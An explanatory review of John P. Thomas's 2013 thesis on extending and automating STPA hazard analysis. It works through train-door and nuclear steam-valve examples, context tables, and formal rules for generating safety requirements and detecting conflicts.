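# John P. Thomas's 2013 thesis on extending and automating STPA hazard analysis

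## What STPA was before the thesis, and what the thesis set out to add

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the search for possible causes of accidents before they happen. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it for systems that combine machinery, software and people, such as aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants. Analysts using STPA work out which commands could do harm, and under what conditions. This lets them find the causes of accidents in which every part works as designed, as well as those caused by broken parts, which are the focus of many older methods.

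John P. Thomas submitted his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, in June 2013 under Leveson's supervision. Thomas (2013) set out to define a mathematical structure underlying STPA and to create procedures for carrying out an analysis systematically. The thesis builds on this work with algorithms that can be used once an analyst has put the findings into a formal notation. The algorithms turn the findings into safety requirements for software and detect conflicts between those requirements and the system's other goals.

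Thomas (2012) had already published a shorter version of the thesis under the same title, as a Sandia National Laboratories report. The thesis adds a nuclear power plant case study and a chapter on large systems.

### What failure-based methods can miss

Thomas argues for STPA by reviewing older hazard analysis methods. One of the most popular is fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories devised in 1961 to study how failures might combine to launch a Minuteman missile by accident. The analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down to the component failures that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR.

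An example from the original Bell study concerns a hot-water tank. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails to lift (A) and the heating also fails to shut off. The heating stays on if the temperature device does not trigger the controller (B), if the controller does not trigger the gas valve (C), or if the gas valve does not close (D):

rupture = A AND (B OR C OR D)

A set of failures sufficient to cause the top event is a cut set, and a cut set is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. Here the minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. Failure of the relief valve (A) appears in all three, so the valve deserves attention first. If the failures are independent and engineers know the probability of each, they can also calculate the probability of a rupture as P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B))(1 − P(C))(1 − P(D))].

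Thomas credits techniques such as fault tree analysis with preventing so many component-failure accidents that other kinds now stand out. But he objects that some causes of accidents don't fit in the tree. The thesis defines a failure as a component's inability to perform the function specified in its requirements. A component that meets a bad requirement has therefore not failed, and the tree has no natural place for it. Software is the clearest example because it doesn't wear out and carries out its instructions even when they are wrong. Analysts often leave it out of the tree or draw a single box labeled "software error", which gives a programmer no idea what to change. The same problem arises when a person follows an unsafe procedure.

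Fault trees also depend on what the analyst thinks of. Thomas cites a 1983 fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It has branches for an alert that never appears and for an air traffic controller who thinks the alert is a false alarm, but none for a controller who does not notice the alert.

Thomas also doesn't think that probabilities can fill the gap. He argues that if engineers put the chance that a requirement is flawed anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, they don't yet know whether it is flawed and should find out. That is a little too strong, since even a rough estimate could help a project decide where to look first, though it would not find the flaw.

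Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their *STPA Handbook* for practitioners, illustrate the problem with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that lost contact on reaching Mars in December 1999. The lander had engines to slow its final descent, and its software had to shut them down as soon as the legs touched the ground. Sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but they also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

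The software ran as programmed, and the engines responded to its command. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software requirements left out the false signal. According to an account in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, engineers knew about the signal and required the software to ignore it, but the requirement was not worded specifically enough. In both accounts, the flaw was in the requirements. The sensor was more at fault than the textbook story suggests. Reviewers for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded that it should have worked as expected electrically, but JPL also found that its design made it sensitive to noise.

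The official inquiry further complicates the example. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, although it had little doubt about this one. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) also says that, before the landing, a team of more than fifty senior experts had drawn up a fault tree for it that included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing to the team, and this satisfied them.

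The fault tree included the right event but provided no way to work out from it what the software needed to know and do. The lander example supports this narrower criticism better than it supports the claim that fault trees overlook software errors.

### The control loop and the two steps

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she first published in 2002. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, which can have causes such as a broken component or a missing requirement. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson presented STPA as the hazard analysis method that follows from this model.

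The basic unit of the model is the control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends control actions (commands) to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process and its surroundings. In software, this consists of stored variables and assumptions in the program. Engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model. The controller uses its process model to choose commands, so it can give a dangerous command when the process model is wrong, even if the controller is in perfect working order. In the Mars Polar Lander, for example, the stored state was "landed" while the spacecraft was still in the air.

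Real systems contain many such loops, one above another. For example, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation commands the physical systems. Analysts draw these relations in a functional diagram called the control structure, which they can sketch before anyone has chosen the hardware.

In 2013, analysts prepared for the two steps of STPA by listing the accidents they wanted to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and by drawing the control structure. A hazard is a system state that, together with worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to a loss.

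In Step 1 they looked for unsafe control actions (UCAs), which the thesis calls hazardous control actions. A UCA is a control action that leads to a hazard when the controller gives it, or does not give it, in a particular context. Four types guided the search:

1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires, or the command goes unheeded.
2. The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard.
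3. A command that could have been safe comes too early, too late or out of order.
4. A safe command stops too soon or goes on too long.

In Step 2, the analysts worked through the control loop to identify how each UCA could occur. They also looked for ways a hazard could arise without a UCA, for instance if a correct command never took effect.

The step numbering has since changed. Leveson and Thomas now divide the method into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify the UCAs, and identify loss scenarios, which are accounts of why a UCA could occur or why a safe command might not take effect. Thomas's Steps 1 and 2 correspond to steps 3 and 4 here, and the preparation that preceded them has become steps 1 and 2. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) still uses the four-step form.

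### The train-door controller

Thomas's running example is an automated controller for the doors of a train. The accidents to prevent are that someone falls out of the train, that a closing door hits someone, and that people remain trapped inside during an emergency. An emergency here means a condition that requires evacuation. Three hazards correspond to these accidents:

- **H-1:** the doors close on a person in the doorway.
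- **H-2:** the doors open while the train is moving or not in a station.
- **H-3:** passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

The wording of such a list determines what counts as unsafe. In the Sandia report, H-2 covered a train away from a station or not aligned with the platform. The thesis explicitly includes motion, which the Sandia version of H-2 did not mention.

With the hazards fixed, the analyst takes each command in turn, goes through the four types, and writes down whatever dangerous situations come to mind. For the door controller Thomas gives a table with roughly these contents:

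| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open doors | During an emergency evacuation (H-3); after the doors have closed on a person or obstacle (H-1) | While the train is moving (H-2); while it is not aligned with a platform (H-2) | Before the train stops or after it starts (H-2); late in an emergency (H-3) | Stops too soon in an emergency stop (H-3) |
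| Close doors | Before the train moves off (H-2) | With a person or object in the doorway (H-1); during an evacuation (H-3) | Before passengers have finished getting on or off (H-1); after the train starts (H-2) | Stops before the doors have fully closed (H-2) |

Thomas also considers situations that are not hazardous under the chosen definitions. If the doors stay shut at an ordinary stop, passengers will be annoyed, but none of the three hazards occurs. Analysts who care about annoyance have to add a hazard for it.

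Each UCA then becomes a constraint on the design, such as a requirement that the doors remain closed while the train is moving. In Step 2, the analyst looks for causes. Suppose the controller closes the doors on someone in the doorway. Its process model may have shown the doorway as clear, perhaps because a sensor had failed or its signal came late. Or every device may have worked, but the designers never provided a signal for an occupied doorway. A search for broken parts would find the failed sensor but could easily miss the signal that was never provided.

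### The gap that Thomas saw

The four types in the door table help with the analysis. Leveson compared them to the guidewords of HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies words such as "more than" and "less than" to each part of a plant. She expected them to give "some assurance of completeness", though engineering expertise would still be necessary.

Thomas was less satisfied, because the types identify the kinds of error to consider but not the situations to consider under each kind. For example, the table lists as hazardous both opening the doors while the train is moving and not opening them during an evacuation. These entries conflict if a fire breaks out on a moving train, but an analyst could fill in all four columns without asking what the controller should do in that case.

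Early applications of STPA used an incomplete list of UCA types, which left out commands that go on too long. Thomas reports that this category was added in 2011, after his more systematic procedure found UCAs that earlier analyses had missed. This is his account of his own procedure, but it is a concrete example of something analysts had overlooked when relying on judgement.

Thomas called the application of STPA up to then "ad-hoc" and said it lacked rigorous procedures, a formal mathematical definition, and model-based design tools. The lack of a formal definition also held up the tools, because an algorithm cannot process an unsafe control action whose meaning depends on the reader's interpretation.

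Thomas illustrates the resulting vagueness with a robotic arm on a space station. For the third type, an analyst might write that the arm "captures space vehicle too early". The phrase fits the type but doesn't specify what "early" is relative to. A requirement based on it, that the arm must not capture the vehicle too early, gives an engineer nothing definite to build or test. Thomas restates the UCA as the arm capturing the vehicle "while vehicle thrusters are on", which names the dangerous condition.

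Designers can use the new wording to change the design, for instance by making the arm wait for confirmation that the thrusters are off. It also shows what information the controller needs. If no feedback tells the controller whether the thrusters are on, the analyst can spot that flaw before anyone has looked for causes. Thomas similarly rewrites a UCA in which a pilot carries out a passing manoeuvre "too late after receiving clearance". In the new version, the pilot passes after the clearance has expired.

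Thomas concedes that his approach is "not infallible" and that it relies on the analyst to identify the relevant conditions, such as those involving the thrusters. He argues that every method requires this. An analyst who writes "too early" has already assumed something about when capture would be safe, without stating the assumption where a colleague could check it. Thomas designed his context tables so that analysts would spell out these conditions and go through their combinations one by one.

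## How to find unsafe control actions with context tables

Thomas first splits every unsafe control action (UCA) into four parts. In the UCA "the operator opens the train doors while the train is moving", the operator is the source controller, and opening the doors is the control action. The type is "provided" because the operator gives the command. The only other type is "not provided". The context is the condition that makes the command hazardous, in this case that the train is moving. If a controller can send the same command to several devices, the analyst can add a destination.

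With only two types, commands that come at the wrong time or last too long have no category of their own. The analyst records timing as part of the context or in extra columns of the table. Duration needs no special treatment if the controller can also tell the process to stop. For example, closing the doors for too long amounts to giving the "stop closing the doors" command too late.

Thomas credits this procedure with the UCA type "applied too long", and an older list confirms that this type was once missing. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) gave four types of inadequate control, the last of which covered a command that stops too soon but not one that goes on too long.

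The control structure already contains the controllers and their commands, so the hard part is identifying the context. Thomas splits the context further into variables and values. For example, "the train is moving" becomes the variable "train motion" with the value "moving". This prompts the analyst to consider the other value, "stopped", and then other variables, such as the train's location. It also lets the analyst check that they have considered every value of a variable.

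The split also shows that the controller's process model must contain at least the variables and values that appear in the hazardous contexts. If opening the doors is hazardous when the train is moving, a controller without information about motion cannot tell a safe command from a hazardous one. For an existing design, the analyst can compare the process model with the hazardous contexts to find missing inputs. For a new one, engineers can use the context variables to decide what feedback to build in. A controller that meets this condition can still be unsafe, since its information can be wrong or late.

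### Deriving the variables from the hazards

Analysts take the first variables from the wording of the hazards. This works because a hazard is by definition a state of the system, which variables and their values can describe. In the train door example, H-1 (the doors close on a person) gives the state of the doorway. H-2 (the doors open while the train is moving or not in a station) gives the train's motion and position, and H-3 (people cannot get out in an emergency) gives whether there is an emergency.

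Larger systems need more levels. Thomas's example is a simplified proton therapy machine, which treats tumours by irradiating a chosen area inside the patient. One hazard is that the machine irradiates a prohibited area. This gives two variables, the area the machine is about to irradiate and the areas it must not irradiate.

These variables are too general for analysing individual parts of the machine, so the analyst works out what determines them. The irradiated area depends on where the patient is relative to the machine and where the beam is aimed. The patient's position depends in turn on the position of the table, which motors and software control, and on the patient's position on the table, which a body cast or bite mould can hold steady. Thomas arranges the variables in a process model hierarchy:

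- Irradiated area
  - Patient position
    - Table position
    - Patient position on the table
  - Beam target
    - Beam energy
    - Beam shape
    - Beam trajectory
  - Beam dose
    - Beam intensity
    - Time at target
- Protected areas (which a radiation oncologist defines)

At the lower levels, the analyst can write UCAs for individual controllers. In one of Thomas's examples, the table controller does not stop a motor when the table reaches the gantry coupling. The hierarchy links this UCA to the hazard through table position, patient position and irradiated area. If engineers later change the table, they can follow these links to find the parts of the analysis they need to redo.

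Some variables concern the future. For a procedure in which one aircraft passes another, Thomas lists the current separation between them, the required separation and the anticipated separation. The anticipated separation depends on each aircraft's position, trajectory and flight plan.

An analyst cannot build such a hierarchy from the hazards alone. Thomas puts beam dose under "irradiated area", although dose is the amount of radiation delivered, not where it goes. Too high a dose to the tumour would not be a hazard under the wording above, so the analyst would need to add one.

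The list of hazards in the train example had a similar gap. In the Sandia report, Thomas wrote that analysts can identify the required variables from the hazard definitions. His tables had a column for train motion, but none of the three hazards mentioned motion. Presumably he added the column because he knew that motion mattered. The thesis fixes the gap by adding motion to H-2. If analysts know that a variable matters but cannot trace it to a hazard, their list of hazards may be incomplete.

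### Choosing the values

Each variable needs a short list of values. A train can travel at any speed, but for the door commands it matters only whether the train is moving, so "stopped" and "moving" are enough. An analyst who later finds that how fast the train is moving matters can split "moving" into "moving slowly" and "moving fast".

The values can be coarse, but together they must cover every possibility. A door, for example, needs the value "partially open" as well as "open" and "closed", because it moves continuously between those two positions. Thomas calls partially open a potentially critical state, and the table would have no row for it if the analyst used only the other two values.

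In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on the method, Thomas includes the value "partially open" and also makes "unknown" a possible value of every variable. "Unknown" describes the controller's information, since the train itself is always either moving or stopped.

Leveson uses TCAS, a system that tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft, to show why "unknown" matters. TCAS gives no instructions below 500 feet, so that it doesn't interfere with landings. If a pilot restarts it in flight and its stored altitude begins at zero, it will give no instructions until it receives an altimeter reading, though the pilot may think it is fully working. If the altitude starts as "unknown" instead, the designers have to decide what TCAS should do until a reading arrives.

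The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so the table gets longer with every added value or variable. Three variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The slides list five variables for the door controller, four with three values each and one with four values, which would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324. Thomas calls the procedure a "brute-force" approach and accepts that it can take a long time when there are many variables.

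Analysts can save much of this work by keeping the variables general at first. For example, Thomas uses one column to cover all kinds of emergency. Separate yes-or-no columns for fire, smoke and toxic gas would turn the 8 contexts into 32, even though the doors need to open for an evacuation whatever its cause. Engineers still have to identify the different emergencies at some point so they can try to prevent them.

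### When giving the command is hazardous

The door controller can give four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Thomas works through "open" in two parts. The analysis is the same whether a person or a computer will control the doors, so analysts can do it before anyone has decided which to use.

In Part 1, the analyst supposes that the controller gives the command, then judges the result in each context. Thomas uses three variables here: motion, emergency and position. He leaves out the doorway, which the slides include, but it doesn't change any of the answers.

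| Train motion | Emergency | Train position | Hazardous if given? | Hazardous if too early? | Hazardous if too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Doesn't matter | No | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Not aligned with platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Aligned with platform | No | No | No |

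"Doesn't matter" means the answer is the same for every value of the variable. Each row with this entry covers two contexts, so five rows cover all eight.

The timing columns matter only where the command is otherwise safe. At a platform with no emergency, opening the doors late only keeps passengers waiting. In an emergency on a stopped train, the controller should open the doors, but opening them late could leave people trapped. A command given before the train has stopped needs no separate timing entry, because the context "moving" already covers it.

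Thomas treats late commands separately from missing ones because, in his experience, analysts find more causes of accidents when they consider lateness explicitly. Some other methods treat a late command as a kind of missing command.

When filling in the answers, the analyst judges whether the command is hazardous in each context, not whether the context itself is dangerous. If a stopped train is on fire, for example, the situation is dangerous but opening the doors is the right thing to do. Thomas also warns against assuming that other safeguards will work. In a nuclear plant, opening a relief valve by mistake is hazardous even if an emergency water supply could provide enough cooling.

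One answer in the table depends on an unstated judgement. Thomas says that the doors of a stopped train should open in an emergency so that people can get out, and he marks the train's position as irrelevant. But H-2, read literally, makes open doors a hazard whenever the train is not in a station, even during an evacuation. The "No" is sensible, but it assumes that getting people out takes priority over H-2, and the analyst should record that assumption.

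### When withholding the command is hazardous

In Part 2, the analyst assumes that the controller does not give the command. The doorway now matters because doors that have closed on someone may need to open again. Four variables with two values each produce 16 contexts, which Thomas reduces to six rows. The last column here shows how many contexts each row covers.

| Train motion | Emergency | Train position | Doorway | Hazardous if not given? | Contexts |
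|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No | Aligned with platform | No person | No | 1 |
| Stopped | No | Not aligned with platform | No person | No | 1 |
| Stopped | No | Aligned with platform | Person | Yes | 1 |
| Stopped | No | Not aligned with platform | Person | No | 1 |
| Stopped | Yes | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Yes | 4 |
| Moving | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | No | 8 |

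The numbers add up to 16, so the table covers every combination. Later in the thesis, Thomas mistakenly writes that the table needs only five rows. That number probably comes from the version in Thomas's Sandia report, which had five rows because it used a single row for a train stopped away from a platform with no emergency.

The thesis splits that row according to whether someone is in the doorway. The answer is "No" in both cases, but for different reasons. If the doorway is clear, nobody needs the doors to open. If someone is caught in them, opening the doors could free the person or let them fall out of the train. For this example, Thomas assumes that keeping the doors closed and alerting a crew member is better. In the slides, he instead concludes that if the doors are closing on an obstruction, not opening them is hazardous whenever the train is stopped, wherever it is. Both answers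 are defensible, but a colleague can only judge between them if the analyst has given the reasons.

An analyst can also miss a problem by entering "doesn't matter". Four of the eight contexts in the row for a moving train are emergencies. Keeping the doors shut in these contexts leads to H-3 if the passengers have no other way out. Thomas describes this situation as a conflict in Part 1, and he suggests letting passengers escape to other carriages while the train brakes. The "No" in Part 2 makes sense if the train has such an escape route; otherwise, the analyst should split the row.

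The two parts together produce six UCAs for the "open" command. The controller gives the command:

- while the train is moving and there is no emergency
- while the train is moving and there is an emergency
- while the train is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency
- more than X seconds after the train stops during an emergency.

The controller does not give the command:

- when the train is stopped at a platform and a person is in the doorway
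- when the train is stopped and there is an emergency.

Adding the words "and there is no emergency" improves on the table that Thomas filled in using only the four UCA types. That table listed opening the doors away from a platform as always hazardous. A programmer who turned this entry into a requirement would have trapped passengers in a burning train stopped between stations.

### Where the procedure can go wrong

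A context table covers every combination of its variables, which can make it look more complete than it is. Suppose the platform is on the left of the train. No column records the side, so no row covers doors that open on the right, above the tracks. Checking the variables against H-2 would not reveal the omission, because the train is stationary and in a station.

Analysts can look for missing variables category by category. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) distinguishes a software controller's internal variables, the interface variables it uses to receive data and commands, and the environmental variables of the components it interacts with. These categories might help an analyst notice a gap, but they cannot guarantee a complete list.

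Analysts can also describe the contexts in ordinary prose, and *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) presents Thomas's tables as the more formal option. As Thomas argues, analysts who avoid the tables still have to find the relevant variables, such as the emergency or the thrusters. But his argument doesn't show that people who use the tables overlook fewer variables. Testing that would require comparing teams that work with and without them. A smaller advantage of the tables is that a reviewer can see from the column headings which variables the analyst considered.

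Timing can remain vague even in a finished table. "Too late" in a column heading is no more precise than the "too early" that Thomas criticised in the robotic arm example. The list of UCAs rewords it as "more than X seconds after the train stops", but someone still has to work out X. It would also be better to count from the moment when the train is stopped and the emergency exists, because if a fire breaks out on a train that has been standing still for ten minutes, the time limit may have passed before the emergency begins.

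Thomas also advises analysts to record their reasons for every answer, including "No". An ordinary list of UCAs omits the safe contexts, so a reader cannot tell whether the analyst judged them safe or never considered them. The reasons are especially important when engineers change the design or use it somewhere new. For example, Thomas's decision to keep the doors closed on a person when the train is away from a platform assumes that a crew member will come to help. If the railway later runs the train without a crew, the analyst will need to reconsider that answer.

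## How to generate safety requirements and detect conflicts

To let software do part of this work, Thomas formally defines an unsafe control action (UCA) as four parts, (SC, T, CA, Co): the source controller, type, control action and context. The controller must be able to give the control action, and no variable may appear twice in the context.

The combination is a UCA only if it can also cause one of the system's hazards, and it remains a candidate until someone judges whether it can.

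A program can list all the candidates from the controllers, their commands, the variables and the values, which engineers know early in a project. It pairs each variable with each of its values, combines the pairs into contexts, and then combines every context with every command and both types. With n variables of two values each, there are 2^n contexts, so each command has 2 × 2^n candidates, or 32 if there are four variables.

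Engineers then strike out the candidates that cannot cause a hazard. Thomas calls this "a trimming exercise" and says they need no training in formal logic to do it. He argues that the program's list includes every real UCA, so the engineers never have to add one.

As with tables made by hand, this is true only for the variables and values the analyst supplied. Timing is another exception, because Thomas adds the questions about early and late commands after the program makes its list. In his nuclear example, one UCA is closing a valve while steam pressure is still high. Pressure is not one of the variables, so no candidate on the list includes it.

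In the Sandia report, Thomas limited the variables to those the hazards refer to, but the thesis allows any variable "relevant to" the hazards and leaves analysts to judge what is relevant.

### From unsafe control actions to requirements

When the engineers have finished trimming, Thomas describes each command with three functions. Each function is true or false in a given context:

- **HP:** giving the command is hazardous.
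- **HNP:** withholding the command is hazardous.
- **R:** the controller must give the command.

Two rules connect them, with the arrow meaning "implies":

HP ⇒ not R

HNP ⇒ R

If HP and HNP are both true in some context, no value of R satisfies both rules. Thomas calls this a conflict. A program can find conflicts by checking whether HP and HNP are both true in any context, and it can do this before anyone has written a requirement.

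R acts as the control algorithm, so the controller gives the command where R is true and withholds it where R is false. The two rules don't determine R's value in every context. For example, when a train is stopped at a platform and there is no emergency, neither opening the doors nor keeping them shut is hazardous. A controller that kept them shut would satisfy both rules, but passengers couldn't board.

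Thomas therefore adds a fourth function, FP, which is true where the system needs the command to do its job. Engineers can fill in tables for FP as they do for hazards. He also adds the rule FP ⇒ R and a check for contexts in which HP and FP are both true. In such a context, the system can't do its job without causing a hazard.

*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* points out that "not provided" in the HNP rule can be read in two ways. The rule could require the controller to send the command at every moment while the context lasts, or only once during that time.

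Thomas writes the resulting requirements in SpecTRM-RL, a formal language that uses tables of AND and OR conditions. In his slides, Thomas gives this table for the "open doors" command:

| Condition | Needed for function | Needed for safety | Needed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors closing on a person | | | True |
| Train aligned with platform | True | | |
| Train stopped | True | True | True |
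| Emergency exists | | True | |

The controller must open the doors if, in at least one column, every condition marked "True" holds. A blank cell means the condition doesn't matter in that column.

### Closing a steam valve in a nuclear power plant

Thomas's larger example is a generalised version of the EPR (Evolutionary Power Reactor), a pressurised water reactor. In this kind of plant, radioactive water carries heat from the reactor to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of clean water. The steam drives a turbine, condenses, and returns to the steam generator as feedwater. A main steam isolation valve on the steam line can cut the steam generator off from the rest of this second loop.

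The valve normally stays open. It may need to close if the feedwater pipe or the steam line leaks, or if a tube in the steam generator ruptures and lets radioactive water into the clean second loop. But with the valve closed, that loop no longer cools the reactor adequately, so other systems have to provide the rest of the cooling.

This gives four variables: the state of the tube, the feedwater pipe, the steam line and the backup cooling. Each has two values, so there are 16 contexts. The hazards are a release of radioactive material, too high a reactor temperature, equipment operating beyond its limits, and an unplanned shutdown. The thesis's two context tables have 16 rows each, which fall into four groups:

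| Rows | Tube, feedwater pipe and steam line | Backup cooling | Hazardous to close? | Hazardous not to close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All intact | Adequate | Yes | No |
| 2–8 | At least one broken | Adequate | No | Yes |
| 9 | All intact | Inadequate | Yes | No |
| 10–16 | At least one broken | Inadequate | Yes | Yes |

(The thesis's table for not closing the valve has "adequate" in row 9, which would repeat row 1 and is evidently a misprint.)

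In row 1, closing the valve shuts down a healthy reactor. In row 9, it also removes cooling that nothing else can replace. Rows 10 to 16 are conflicts because closing the valve removes cooling that the reactor needs, but leaving it open spreads radioactive water through the second loop or lets the steam generator lose its water, depending on what has broken.

Thomas consulted nuclear engineers and regulators about these seven rows and found that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered them. For the purposes of the research, the consensus was to make two assumptions:

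- **Row 10 (only the tube has ruptured):** keep the valve open to get as much cooling as possible, even though this contaminates the second loop and makes costly repairs necessary.
- **Rows 11 to 16 (the feedwater pipe, the steam line or both are leaking):** close the valve to keep water in the steam generator, although this helps only for a time.

The valve must then close in 13 contexts, the seven in rows 2 to 8 and the six in rows 11 to 16. Software can reduce the 13 to a single line:

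close = feedwater leak OR steam line leak OR (tube rupture AND adequate backup cooling)

According to Thomas, existing controllers ignore the state of the backup cooling and may close the valve automatically after any rupture. If "any rupture" includes leaks in the two pipes, such a controller would close the valve in the same 13 contexts and one more, row 10, in which a tube has ruptured, both pipes are intact and the backup cooling is inadequate.

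Thomas suggests that software could resolve some conflicts by ranking the hazards and choosing the command that leads to the less important one. That would not work well here, because in all seven rows both choices can overheat the reactor and damage equipment. In rows 11, 12 and 14, the tables list all four hazards for closing the valve and only two for leaving it open, yet the consensus was to close it because of how much water would remain for cooling. A list of hazards doesn't include that information.

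The thesis's appendix also states the results in ordinary sentences, which reintroduce a conflict. One safety constraint requires closing the valve when either pipe leaks and the backup cooling is inadequate. Another forbids closing it when a tube has ruptured and the backup cooling is inadequate. Rows 13, 15 and 16 have both a ruptured tube and a leak, so the constraints contradict each other there. The formula avoids this because it gives only one answer for each row.

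The case study covered only one steam generator and its valve, used public information, and was funded by a limited grant from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Thomas says that experts need to review the two assumptions, and that he meant to raise questions about safety rather than give final answers. The finding about earlier analyses is also tentative, and he doesn't say which analyses he means. No second team studied the valve with another method, so the case study can't show whether engineers needed context tables to find the seven conflicts.

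### Conflicts that the check can miss

The check for conflicts compares only the answers analysts enter. Thomas describes a conflict over whether to open the doors of a moving train in an emergency. He marks giving the command as hazardous in his first door table, but marks withholding it as not hazardous in his second. HP is therefore true and HNP is false, so the check would report no conflict.

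Thomas uses the same situation in his slides to demonstrate the check. He marks both giving and withholding the command as hazardous, so the check finds the conflict. However, an earlier slide marks withholding the command as not hazardous.

The answer "No" makes sense for a train whose passengers can escape to other carriages, but an analyst who assumes this solution when answering hides the conflict that made it necessary. It would be safer to fill in both tables for the current design, let the program find the conflicts, and change the answers only after the engineers have changed the design. This would also follow Thomas's advice not to assume that other safeguards will work.

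The slides also contain a conflict that Thomas doesn't mention. His tables mark both opening the doors and not opening them as hazardous when the train is stopped away from a platform, there is no emergency, and the doors are closing on someone. But the last column of the SpecTRM-RL table above requires the controller to open them then, which breaks the rule HP ⇒ not R. Running the check on every context would have revealed the problem from the analyst's existing entries. The thesis avoids the conflict by marking not opening the doors as safe in that context.

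### Filling in larger tables

Judging every row by hand becomes impractical as tables grow, so Thomas suggests that engineers write general rules and let software apply them. For example, engineers can write a rule that closing the valve when backup cooling is inadequate can overheat the reactor, and the software then fills in that hazard for rows 9 to 16.

The slides give three rules that fill in the whole table for not closing the valve. Leaving the valve open is not hazardous if nothing has broken. It leads to all four hazards if a tube has ruptured, and to overheating and equipment damage if only the feedwater pipe or the steam line leaks.

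Software can also report rules that contradict each other and rows that no rule covers. Thomas says a few rules have been enough to fill tables with hundreds of rows. A wrong rule can put the same mistake in many rows, but reviewers have far fewer statements to check.

The tables so far use general variables, such as whether the train is moving, which a real controller has to work out from its sensors. Thomas has engineers define how each general variable depends on the sensor readings. A program then substitutes the readings into the general table to produce a much more detailed one.

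For the train doors, the detailed table has ten inputs: a light curtain across the doorway, a door force sensor, three speed sensors, two platform sensors, and signals for fire, smoke and toxic gas. Each input has two possible values, so the table has 2^10 = 1,024 rows. Thomas doesn't expect anyone to read it. The program turns the table into requirements and simplifies them to a short, logically equivalent form that experts can review.

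The definitions that link sensors to variables introduce further assumptions. In one row of Thomas's table, two speed sensors read "stopped", the third reads "moving", and there is smoke and toxic gas. Keeping the doors closed is listed as not hazardous, evidently because the controller treats the train as moving if even one sensor reads "moving". If the third sensor is faulty, the train is stopped and the passengers are trapped. The table's assessment is based on the state that the controller infers, which may differ from the real one. Thomas recognises that this inference can be wrong and says that analysts may find such flaws only at this level of detail.

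The same problem arises in the nuclear plant, where no sensor directly detects a ruptured tube. In Thomas's example, the controller infers a rupture if the water level in the steam generator is too high or if the water is radioactive. He reports that the existing automatic protection system does not act on a sign of radioactivity alone. He suggests that regulators ask the designers to give radioactivity more weight so that the system can detect a rupture earlier.

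### What Thomas left to engineers

Thomas did not think software could carry out the whole analysis early in a project. To decide which candidates are hazardous, a program would need a complete and accurate model of how every component behaves. Engineers usually have no such model at that stage, and even later, models of physical components only approximate reality. He also saw an advantage in starting without such a model, since engineers can then use the hazards to shape the design instead of adding safeguards afterwards.

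According to Thomas, software can find conflicts, but the best solution is often a design change that someone has to invent. People also have to work out most of the causes of each unsafe control action (UCA), although a program can draft basic scenarios for them to start from.

Engineers could also use the two rules to check an existing specification by taking R from it and looking for any context that breaks either rule. Thomas proposes this use but does not demonstrate it. The closest he comes is an informal comparison of existing valve controllers with his result. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* describes later work of this kind by others, which verified STPA requirements against design models and source code.

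Thomas demonstrated generating requirements for both the doors and the valve. He reports that a software tool produced the safety columns of the door table. That tool was probably only a prototype, since Suo (2016) wrote in *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA*, a master's thesis that Thomas co-advised, that nobody had yet developed tools to support this step.

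## What later STPA practice and tools kept and changed

The tutorial chapter on STPA in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) keeps Thomas's structure for an unsafe control action (UCA) but teaches analysts to find UCAs without context tables. Analysts instead consider the four UCA types for each command and describe the contexts in ordinary prose, much as they did before 2013. Some software tools still use context tables, and Thomas has since developed a more formal way to search for causes.

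### Unsafe control actions in the Handbook

The Handbook's main example is Autobrake, an automatic controller that applies an aircraft's wheel brakes after landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff. One unsafe control action (UCA) is Autobrake giving the brake command during a normal takeoff. Leveson and Thomas divide this UCA into five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to the hazards.

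The first four parts of a UCA come from the thesis. Thomas already required that every UCA be able to cause a hazard, but he treated this as a condition rather than a part of the UCA. Writing down the link to the hazard lets a reviewer check it.

The Handbook also includes timing and duration in the type, which in the thesis could only be "provided" or "not provided". For example, Autobrake may brake more than a certain number of seconds (still to be determined) after touchdown. Naming the event to count from avoids the vagueness that Thomas criticised in "too early".

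Leveson and Thomas add a check for commands that have a strength or direction. For example, autobrake can brake too weakly, or brake harder on one side and turn the aircraft. The door and valve commands in Thomas's thesis had no such settings, so his tables did not need to cover strength or direction.

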